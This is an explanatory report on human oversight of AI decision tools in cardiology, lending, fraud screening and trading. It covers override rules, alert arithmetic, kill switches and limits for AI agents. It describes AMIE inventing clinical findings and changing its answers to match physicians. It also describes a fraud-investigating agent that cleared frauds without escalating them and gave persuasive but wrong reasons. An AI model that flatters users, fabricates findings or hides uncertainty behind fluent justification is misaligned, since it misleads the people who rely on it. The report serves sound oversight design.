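*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart muscle disease. Two of them assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. Subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE.

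Evaluators found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the assessments made without AI and 13.1% of those made with it. Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unassisted assessments and 17.8% of the AI-assisted ones. The evaluators preferred the AI-assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%.

Several features of the task probably helped. The diseases were rare, so a generalist had a lot to gain from specialist knowledge. Much of the gain came from filling gaps, and a cardiologist who has forgotten a test can usually see at once that a reminder makes sense. The cardiologists could also see the original images and recordings from the heart tests, while AMIE read only written reports of them. This let the cardiologists catch some of the findings AMIE made up, such as an abnormality of the heart muscle that no report mentioned.

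AMIE often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it. This helps when the cardiologist is right, but the echo effect in the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that a language model may also change its answer to match a physician who is wrong. The cardiologists thought that AMIE had invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, which excludes any inventions they missed. All the cases were from the past, so the assessments did not affect anyone's care.

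### Choosing a design and testing it with planted errors

Some design choices take so little effort that the present evidence is enough to justify them. The software should obtain the AI's answer before the model sees the physician's opinion. Goh and colleagues suggest building a tested prompt into the record system so that physicians don't have to write a good one themselves. If a model's first choice is often wrong, showing one diagnosis with its supporting findings is probably safer than showing a list of five, though Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit more accurate models. Warnings should apply to particular cases, and a hospital should not display a general accuracy figure unless it has checked that the figure still holds.

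These methods may not work with another model or in another clinic, so a hospital should test its own arrangement. It can take past cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the AI's recommendations, and see how clinicians respond. The system's own past errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The test should include both missed findings and false alarms, and each case should contain enough evidence for a careful clinician to catch the error.

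A second group of clinicians has to assess the same cases without AI. Otherwise the hospital will blame the advice for mistakes that people would have made anyway, like the 38.8% in the Spanish study. Suppose the test gives these scores:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI's advice is right | 80% | 92% |
| Cases where the AI's advice is wrong | 60% | 45% |

Wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy by 15 points and right advice raises it by 12, so the AI improves accuracy overall as long as it is wrong in fewer than 12 / (12 + 15) = 44% of cases. To predict results in practice, the hospital should weight the two rows by the system's real error rate, not by the share of errors in the test. If the AI is wrong in 5% of real cases, clinicians will score 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 45 = 89.7% with it and 79% without it.

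That is augmentation without synergy, since the AI alone would score 95%. If the hospital has to keep clinicians involved, it can try a new design on similar cases and check whether the 45% rises without the 92% falling.

Asking clinicians whether they trust the system is no substitute for such a test. In the pilot study of clinicians' trust, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

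The share of planted errors is a compromise. If a third of the recommendations are wrong, clinicians may become suspicious and do better than they would at work. But if 5% are wrong, a clinician who assesses 40 cases sees only two errors, and a test with 25 clinicians yields 50 decisions on wrong advice. A low rate is more practical when a larger set of cases is spread over several weeks. A hospital that plants errors during live work must also ensure that the software reveals each one before the clinician's decision can affect a patient.

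## Deciding when staff may overrule the AI in lending and investment advice

In most of the medical experiments, the clinician and the AI worked from the same case file. A loan officer, by contrast, can question the borrower and learn something that is missing from the credit model's data, which is the best reason for letting staff overrule a model. But an officer may also depart from the model to meet a target or do a friend a favour. A bank needs rules that let officers use what they learn but stop them from overruling the model for these other reasons.

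### From score to loan

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, decides on loans. A customer officer helps the applicant fill in the forms. The lender's AI estimates the risk by combining the answers with more than 20,000 other variables, from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and spending records. It then recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The lender randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who reads the AI's report and spends about 30 minutes online with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer makes the final decision on all four points and has to write down the reasons. The lender learns the outcome months later, when the borrower repays or falls behind.

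The AI relies on hard information, such as accounts, income and payment history, which fits into a standard record. The loan officer can add soft information, which comes out in conversation and is difficult to record in a standard way. For example, one officer noted that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within a month or two, and another thought a borrower's son might help with repayments.

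Loan officers at this lender made the decisions until 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought in experienced officers again, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, some of them harder to judge from records alone.

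### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a bank gains 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on a default. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit is

100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p

which is positive only if p is below 10%. The model puts an applicant's risk at 12%, so the bank would expect to lose 20 and the model advises a refusal. In the interview, the officer learns that the applicant has just signed a long contract with a reliable customer, and lowers the estimate to 8%. The bank now expects to gain 20. Since a refusal would have earned nothing, the override is worth 20. If the officer is mistaken and the risk is still 12%, it costs 20.

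The further an applicant's risk is from the 10% threshold, the stronger the evidence an officer needs to overrule the AI. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by the ratio of how common that evidence is among borrowers who default to how common it is among those who repay. At a 12% risk the odds are 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136, and at 10% they are 0.111. To lower the applicant's risk from 12% to the threshold, the evidence must be 0.136 / 0.111 = 1.2 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default.

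| Model's estimate of default risk | Expected profit from lending | How many times as common the evidence must be among borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −20 | 1.2 |
| 20% | −100 | 2.3 |
| 30% | −200 | 3.9 |
| 50% | −400 | 9 |

A new contract or a supportive family could easily be 1.2 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, but an officer can learn very little in half an hour that is nine times as common. A bank can therefore reasonably give officers more freedom near the threshold than far from it.

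The evidence also has to be something the model has not used. If the model's estimate already accounts for the contract, an officer who counts it again will be too optimistic.

### A slider for trade credit

In an early trial, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019, *Machine + Man*) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to adjust a model's recommendations. The 428 firms in the trial supplied goods on credit to other businesses. They got credit scores and recommended credit limits from a company called Credit2B, whose model predicted whether a customer would pay late. The researchers randomly gave half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits using their own knowledge. The other firms saw only the model's figures and based their decisions mainly on those.

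Firms with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. However, the slider detectably reduced credit risk only for private companies with no public accounts and no presence on social media. Models have gained access to more data since 2019, so there are probably fewer companies on which a supplier has much more information than the model.

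The slider had a different effect where suppliers were competing for the same customer. Firms that had it took on worse credit risks, but their sales orders also grew more. This may have been a sensible trade, since the model predicted only late payment and a supplier also wants to sell. A manager who reviewed these overrides only against late payments would have called them mistakes. (The trial was short, and Costello serves on Credit2B's advisory board.)

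Unlike the slider trial, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared an algorithm with the human process. In this randomised experiment in car lending, the algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits, with default rates 6.8% lower. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Chen and colleagues attribute the algorithm's advantage partly to people's difficulty with hard (quantitative) information in complex cases and partly to their incentive to underprice loans to win business. Sending every complicated application to a person would therefore be a mistake, because the model is probably better when the complication is in the accounts.

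### Few overrides, aimed at contradictions

In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether the evaluators could see the reasons for the algorithm's assessments. In all four combinations, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, a result few other field experiments have found.

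In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gain came from correcting a small number of its errors. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because the factors it highlighted were inconsistent with one another. In a hypothetical case, software might recommend a refusal while listing a steady income and a clean payment record among its main reasons. Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases. The joint decisions wrongly rejected fewer applicants without significantly increasing the approvals that ended in default.

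Explanations worked better here than for the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning, perhaps because a short list of factors is easy to check for contradictions.

*1 + 1 > 2?* reports another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the algorithm's decisions only when they had both rich information and explanations. The two experiments differ on whether one of these is enough, but evaluators with both made the decisions better in each experiment.

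It also helps to tell people which inputs the algorithm uses. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them the algorithm's inputs reduced the problem. A bank could do the same by listing the model's inputs on the officer's screen.

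### When loan officers added value and when they lost it

Chen and colleagues followed 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Zhejiang lender approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI, approving an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, while the AI recommended an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of these loans.

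The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each. Chen and colleagues estimated that they would have earned 12,109 yuan, about 8% less, under the AI's recommendations. But the results varied widely, and officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

The average gain is less impressive than it looks. Nobody could observe how the same loans would have turned out on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have used the same share of a smaller credit limit and defaulted just as often. The officers also approved 27% more credit to earn 9% more profit, and very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay. Lending more nearly always looks good when losses are rare, so a downturn would be a harder test of the officers' decisions.

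Comparing groups of loans is more informative. The table shows how much more or less the officers added to profit when a loan had a particular feature. The figures are rounded and converted to yuan per 100,000 yuan lent. On the same scale, the officers added about 210 yuan on average.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
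| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
| A client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +220 |
| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
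| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |

The notes on families and lawsuits are good examples of soft information, and they were associated with better decisions. The losses need more careful interpretation because this was not a trial. The evidence on hometown ties is probably the strongest, since the lender assigned applications at random and officers could not choose to handle those from their hometowns. These ties seem to have made officers too lenient, although they could also have given them useful knowledge of the borrower.

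Chen and colleagues read two of the other losses as signs of algorithm aversion. They argue that officers should know the AI is better at weighing up several debts, and that officers need not ask for accounts it has already analysed. One officer did tell them that "we have better judgement than the model". But borrowers with several debts may be harder to judge, and an officer who asks for the accounts may be checking them conscientiously.

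The lender created some of the pressure by putting up a large screen in the meeting room that showed every officer's progress in real time, so officers could see when they were falling behind. It also relied on loan officers to visit and monitor the customer officers, who might misrepresent an application to get it approved. Chen and colleagues suspect that loan officers made fewer of these visits to remote provinces.

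### Paying for quality as well as quantity

Until July 2024, the lender's performance reviews did not explicitly count the quality of an officer's loans. The lender then introduced a formula that gave equal weight to the number of loans approved and the default rate of those approved in the previous 12 months.

In the second half of the year, soft information about families and business prospects was associated with larger gains. The losses on loans with hometown ties or from remote areas shrank and were no longer statistically significant. However, officers who were behind their colleagues now lost more, perhaps because half of the formula still rewarded volume. Officers also lost more on the loans that Chen and colleagues associate with algorithm aversion, and the losses in busy hours and around holidays became significant. A plausible explanation is that officers who had to answer for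 defaults trusted their own judgement more and put more effort into each case, which made them more tired.

The lender changed the formula for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, it also separated the loan officers' department from the sales department, which may partly explain the improvement on hometown and remote loans.

### Showing officers less of the score

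A loan officer with no soft information can still err by giving too much weight to their own reading of facts the model has already used. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether a simplified risk signal would help. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each specialist judged 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. An AI rated each applicant's chance of repaying on time from 0 to 100.

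| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists would have been right 66% of the time if they had approved everyone, and 82% if they had always followed the AI. Adjusting for differences between applications reduced the advantage of the "above 50" signal over the full score from 4 points to about 3, but the advantage remained significant.

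Hiding information can help a specialist who gives the AI too little weight, though it would not help a perfectly rational one. Suppose the AI scores an application at 55 and the specialist dislikes something in it. If the specialist sees the 55, they refuse the loan, although approval is the better bet. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, they approve, because the average score above 50 is a much stronger recommendation than a 55. Nothing changes for an applicant who scores 95, because the specialist would have approved that loan anyway. The less detailed signal helps by grouping cases that people tend to get wrong with cases that they get right.

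The threshold has to reflect the cost of each kind of error. It was 50% in this experiment because a bad approval and a wrongful refusal cost the specialist the same. If a bank gains 100 from a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, the right threshold is a 90% chance of repayment, and a 50% threshold would let through loans that lose money on average. Officers should not choose the threshold themselves, because when Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists which one they wanted, many picked a figure above 50%.

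Specialists in this experiment could not interview anyone, and the AI had all the information they had. An officer with soft information needs to know how far the applicant is from the threshold, because evidence that justifies lending at an estimated risk of 12% may be much too weak at 30%. A few bands, such as "clearly acceptable", "borderline" and "clearly too risky", might be a good compromise, but the experiment did not test them.

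### A banker's final say over AI investment advice

Customers are free to ignore investment advice, so giving a banker the final say over an AI can change the quality of the advice, customers' willingness to follow it, or both. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately at a large German savings bank that was considering offering personal loans as an investment.

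In one study, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default had been correct for 73% of a large set of test loans. The bankers moved towards the AI's view, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overruling the AI did not clearly make the advice better or worse, though with so few bankers a modest loss of accuracy is possible.

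The researchers then gave 130 customers at two branches 100 euros to invest in each of ten loans. A lottery selected some customers to receive the actual result of one decision. Customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and a second heard that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

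Customers followed the advice of the banker with the AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the advice of the AI alone. Even on the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if a banker was involved and 68% if not. The effect was larger for riskier loans. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both, so the combination itself does not seem to have impressed customers. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust.

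Greater trust helped these customers because the advice was fairly good, with both sources right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45% higher when the banker was involved. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding a near-total loss, so customers' average earnings may not have risen by that much.

The benefit depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose customers follow the advice in 15.5 more decisions out of 100, and it is right 70% of the time. In those decisions they are now right 70% of the time instead of 30%, which gives 15.5 × 0.4 = 6.2 more correct decisions. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, they would make 15.5 × 0.2 = 3.1 fewer correct decisions. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result where the AI is unreliable.

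A bank could therefore exploit its customers' trust by putting a banker's name on AI advice that the banker had no time to check. For each loan, the customers saw the recommendation most of the bankers had given, so the experiment does not show how well one careless banker would do.

### Being seen to follow the AI

Officers may also care how their use of the AI looks to a manager. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this outside lending. He hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with an AI's help and told them that an evaluator's ratings would help decide who got better-paid work. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some freelancers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

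Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases and were accurate 76.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for the others. They knew that the evaluator was told to judge them only on expected accuracy, and it made no difference when Almog told them that the evaluator knew about their good records. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look less confident in their own judgement.

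That fear was reasonable, because when returning workers rated one another, they marked a person down slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on choosing someone accurate.

Lending carries much more risk than sorting images, and a loan officer whose manager also sees the model's estimate may feel pressure to agree with it rather than to disagree. It is unclear which pressure is stronger in a bank, but neither is related to whether the borrower will repay.

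### Rules for overrides

Only an officer who has interviewed the applicant, or has found an error or contradiction in the model's output, should be able to overrule the model. Officers should hand over applications from people they have personal ties to. They should have less authority to overrule the model the further an application is from the approval threshold. If the break-even risk is 10%, for example, a bank might let an officer approve loans alone up to an estimated risk of 15%, require a second officer up to 25%, and send anything higher to a credit committee. Officers should also be able to leave a borderline case until the next morning, since they seem to make worse overrides when tired.

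Before making the decision, the officer should record the new fact, how they checked it, why the model did not already include it, and the revised estimate of the risk. A comment such as "good impression of the applicant" is not enough. If officers choose from a fixed list of reasons, with room for comments, the bank can count how often each reason proves right. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort officers' comments by topic, and a bank could use the same method to find soft information worth adding to its credit model.

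Managers should judge overrides by profits and defaults, and also by sales if the bank deliberately accepts more risk to win a customer. They should not set a target for how often officers agree with the model. If 8% of the loans an officer approves against the model's advice default, the bank would need about 700 such loans before a 95% confidence interval excluded the break-even rate of 10%. At the Zhejiang lender, an average officer would take about a year and a half to make that many. Managers can get results sooner by combining all officers' overrides and comparing outcomes by the reason given.

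Overrides that turn an approval into a refusal are harder to review because the bank cannot see whether the applicant would have repaid. Where the law permits, a bank can approve a small random sample of these applicants anyway. If their true risk is 12%, each loan in the invented example costs the bank 20 on average, so a test with 200 loans costs about 4,000. The Zhejiang lender could not have learned much from its past refusals because Chinese privacy law did not allow it to keep rejected applicants' information.

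Reviewers need to check both the model and the loan officers for unfair treatment. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan asked people to act as loan officers using an AI's predictions of default. Participants were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers, but they tended to avoid the explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. Officers can also add their own bias. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* found that people evaluating microloan applications favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about female applicants.

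Someone whose pay does not depend on loan volume or repayment should compare how officers treat applicants from different groups who have similar scores. Suppose that, among applicants with an estimated risk of 10–15%, officers approve 30% of one group and 20% of another. Soft information might explain the gap, so the reviewer should also check how many of the approved loans defaulted. If 11% of the first group's loans default and only 6% of the second's, the officers have probably demanded stronger evidence from the second group. The reviewer should check the reasons for overrides in the same way. Recommendations from existing clients were associated with higher profits in Zhejiang, but a bank that relies heavily on them will favour applicants who already know its customers.

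## Setting warnings, hard limits and stop procedures in banks and markets

A loan officer can leave a difficult application until the next morning, but a bank that screens payments for fraud has seconds to approve or hold each one. Trading software can send thousands of orders while someone reads a warning. Staff can't review every decision at that speed, so the bank has to decide in advance which ones to interrupt and how firmly.

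### Three kinds of safeguard

A warning interrupts a person, who can dismiss it and carry on. It suits decisions where that person has time to check and may have information the software lacks, for example that a customer making an unusually large payment is buying a house. Warnings have to be right fairly often, or people stop reading them.

A hard limit prevents an action, and no single person can override it. The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on a trading error at Citigroup calls this a "hard" block and a dismissible warning a "soft" one. Hard limits suit actions that are almost never legitimate and could do great damage before anyone checked them. They will occasionally block something legitimate, so a bank should set them well above its normal level of business and let a second person approve exceptions.

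A stop procedure is for a system that is already doing harm, perhaps for reasons nobody understands yet. It specifies what triggers a stop, who can order one and how to cut the system off. British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill switch" that immediately withdraws all their unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The switch can't undo trades that have already gone through. If a bank halts its payment system, its customers can't pay anyone, so the procedure should let staff stop one part and leave the rest running.

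### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are frauds. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest payments:

- Frauds flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Honest payments flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
- Total alerts: 5,085, of which 90 / 5,085 = 1.8% are real

Most of the system's alerts are false, even though it sounds accurate, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1. An alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises them only from 1:999 to about 1:55.

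*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives an illustrative workload of 18 alerts per reviewer per shift, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours. At that pace, the bank needs 283 reviewers a day, and each finds a fraud about once every three shifts. A reviewer who cleared every alert unread would be right 98.2% of the time and would be rated highly by a manager who measured only accuracy. These conditions encourage alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after receiving many that did not matter.

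Catching more of the frauds does little to help the reviewers. Flagging fewer honest payments helps a great deal:

| System | Alerts | Frauds flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,094 | 99 | 1.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 170 | 70 | 41% |

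If the bank has 20 reviewers, they can check 360 alerts a day. Taking the first system's alerts in random order, they would reach about six of the 90 frauds. With the last system, they could check every alert and reach all 70 frauds it flags. A bank can get much the same benefit from a sensitive system by checking its riskiest alerts first. The payment amount also matters because, at a 1.8% chance of fraud, the expected loss is about $350 on a $20,000 payment but less than $1 on a $50 payment, too little to justify a 20-minute review.

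Real systems are often about as bad as the invented one. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that over 95% of alerts about money laundering and suspicious trading are false. Half of the alerts from the paper's own model were correct, but it was tested on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. It caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. If only one account in 1,000 were suspicious, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct at the same rates. A bank buying a screening system should therefore ask what share of the accounts in the vendor's test were suspicious.

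### Finding money mules in Singapore

OCBC, a Singaporean bank, improved its alerts by limiting them to the number its staff could investigate. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's search for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank set a high threshold to keep the queue to that size. It accepted that the model would miss roughly one mule in five. That estimate comes only from reviewed cases, so the true share may be higher.

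The bank's old rules produced 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them as money mules. The new system produced 302 a month, and they confirmed 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, while false alarms fell from about 82 to about 33.

An early version showed analysts charts of the factors behind each score, but the charts took them a long time to interpret. The bank now uses a language model to turn the ten most important factors into a short written explanation. Analysts said these explanations made alerts easier to assess, and they still make the final decision.

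Much of the improvement is probably real, given its size. But the figures cover one month at one bank, whose own staff wrote the paper. The analysts also read the system's case for suspicion before they confirmed the alerts, so persuasion may account for some of the 89%. In testing, the language models sometimes exaggerated a factor's importance as much as tenfold. OCBC could measure the effect of the explanations by hiding them on a random sample of alerts and comparing the share that analysts confirm with and without them.

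### When an AI agent investigates the alert

Some banks have also handed the investigation of alerts to AI agents, which look up records and write a report on each case. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, told American Banker that agents halve the time it takes to research an alert (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated AI drafts of suspicious-activity reports at 61% for time saved and 70% for completeness. These figures don't measure whether the resulting decisions were right. According to *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this research, most evaluations don't test the systems with the people who would use them.

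Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, checked an agent's decisions. A conventional classifier scored simulated mobile payments, and the agent investigated 60 that the classifier was unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The agent had access to the payment, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts' other connections, and similar past cases. The classifier alone was right on 43 of the 60, and the agent was right on 39.

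The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment that the classifier had classified as fraudulent. Six of the eight were frauds. In one case the classifier put the chance of fraud at 68%, and the receiving account had taken transfers from nine different senders. In its report, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It cleared the payment anyway because the most similar past case was legitimate.

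Sharma concludes that the agent's coherent written reasons were "a source of misplaced confidence". No fraud analyst read the reports, however, so the study supports the slightly narrower claim that coherent reasons accompanied wrong decisions. The study is also small. If the agent's departures were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. The agent ran on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, and a current one might well do better. Access to evidence also matters. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model that saw only the basic alert did worse than conventional models, but a system that also retrieved evidence about the case did best of all.

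Even so, a bank could easily miss a problem like this in live use. The agent cleared at least six of the 30 frauds, the ones that the classifier had caught. Fewer than two in 1,000 of the simulated payments with middling scores were frauds. If the agent cleared those payments at the same rates, more than 99.8% of the payments it cleared would be honest, but it would still let through at least a fifth of the frauds. A manager who checked a random sample of cleared payments would probably find nothing wrong.

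Disagreement between the agent and the classifier was a better sign of the agent's errors than the quality of the prose. The agent could pass a case to a person but never did, so Sharma tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent disagreed with a fairly confident classifier. The rule picked out two cases, both errors by the agent, but Sharma wrote it after seeing the results. Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have given that person a chance to catch six of the agent's 21 errors. The classifier made the other 15 errors too, so checking disagreements would have missed them.

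### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how Knight lost over $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the code, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

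From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

At the market opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The software did not enforce the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it or raise an alarm. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, and at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in the first second.

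Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A second technician could have found the missed server in July, and anyone who read the emails had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. After that, someone with the authority to disconnect the servers could have stopped the losses without knowing their cause. Each minute of delay cost Knight an average of more than $10 million. Knight paid a $12 million fine to settle the case (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with its losses.

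### Citigroup, 2022

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units box instead of the value box, which created a basket worth $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the sequence almost minute by minute.

The trader checked one field to confirm the value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked about right. At 8:56 a single pop-up showed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. A last box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion,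 and the trader clicked "OK".

Monitoring staff then received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. When European share prices fell, that desk phoned other traders and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out most of the warnings it should have shown. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

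The trader found the mistake at 9:07, after noticing on another screen that the desk's position was hugely negative when it should have been positive. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, ending at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

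The 711 warnings and 284 alerts did not stop any of this. Automatic blocks and suspensions held back orders worth more than $400 billion but let others through. One limit blocked any order above $2 billion for a single company's shares, but the basket's 349 orders averaged $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which is 69 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than a hundredth of what the trader entered. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire basket without blocking ordinary trades of the intended size.

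Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved by more than a set limit. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed the change. Temporary changes to a limit should therefore expire automatically unless someone renews them.

### Limits for AI agents

Knight's failure began with old code on a server and Citigroup's with a typing mistake. Neither involved modern AI, but the safeguards that would have worked also apply to AI because they do not depend on the cause of the error. A cap on the total value of orders stops a bad order equally well whether it comes from a typo, a bug or an AI agent's poor judgement. With AI agents, it is even more important that staff can stop the system first and investigate afterwards, because working out why an agent did something can take longer than finding a missed server.

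A limit on an AI agent's payments has to cover the total across all accounts and over time, because an agent that can't make a $50,000 payment might make five payments of $10,000. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. If a bank lets an agent pay suppliers, a warning could prompt an employee to confirm any new supplier's bank details, a hard limit could cap total payments at $100,000 a day, and a stop procedure could let any employee in the department suspend the agent while people pay urgent invoices by hand.

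British regulators are moving in this direction. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch would have done little for Knight without a rule on when to use it. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that when the FCA reviewed a sample of trading firms in 2025, it found that some still had unclear ownership of controls, inconsistent records of testing and too few resources for surveillance.

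One firm's limits also can't deal with every danger, because AI agents at different firms might all sell at once while each stays within its own limit. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### A test with a planted error

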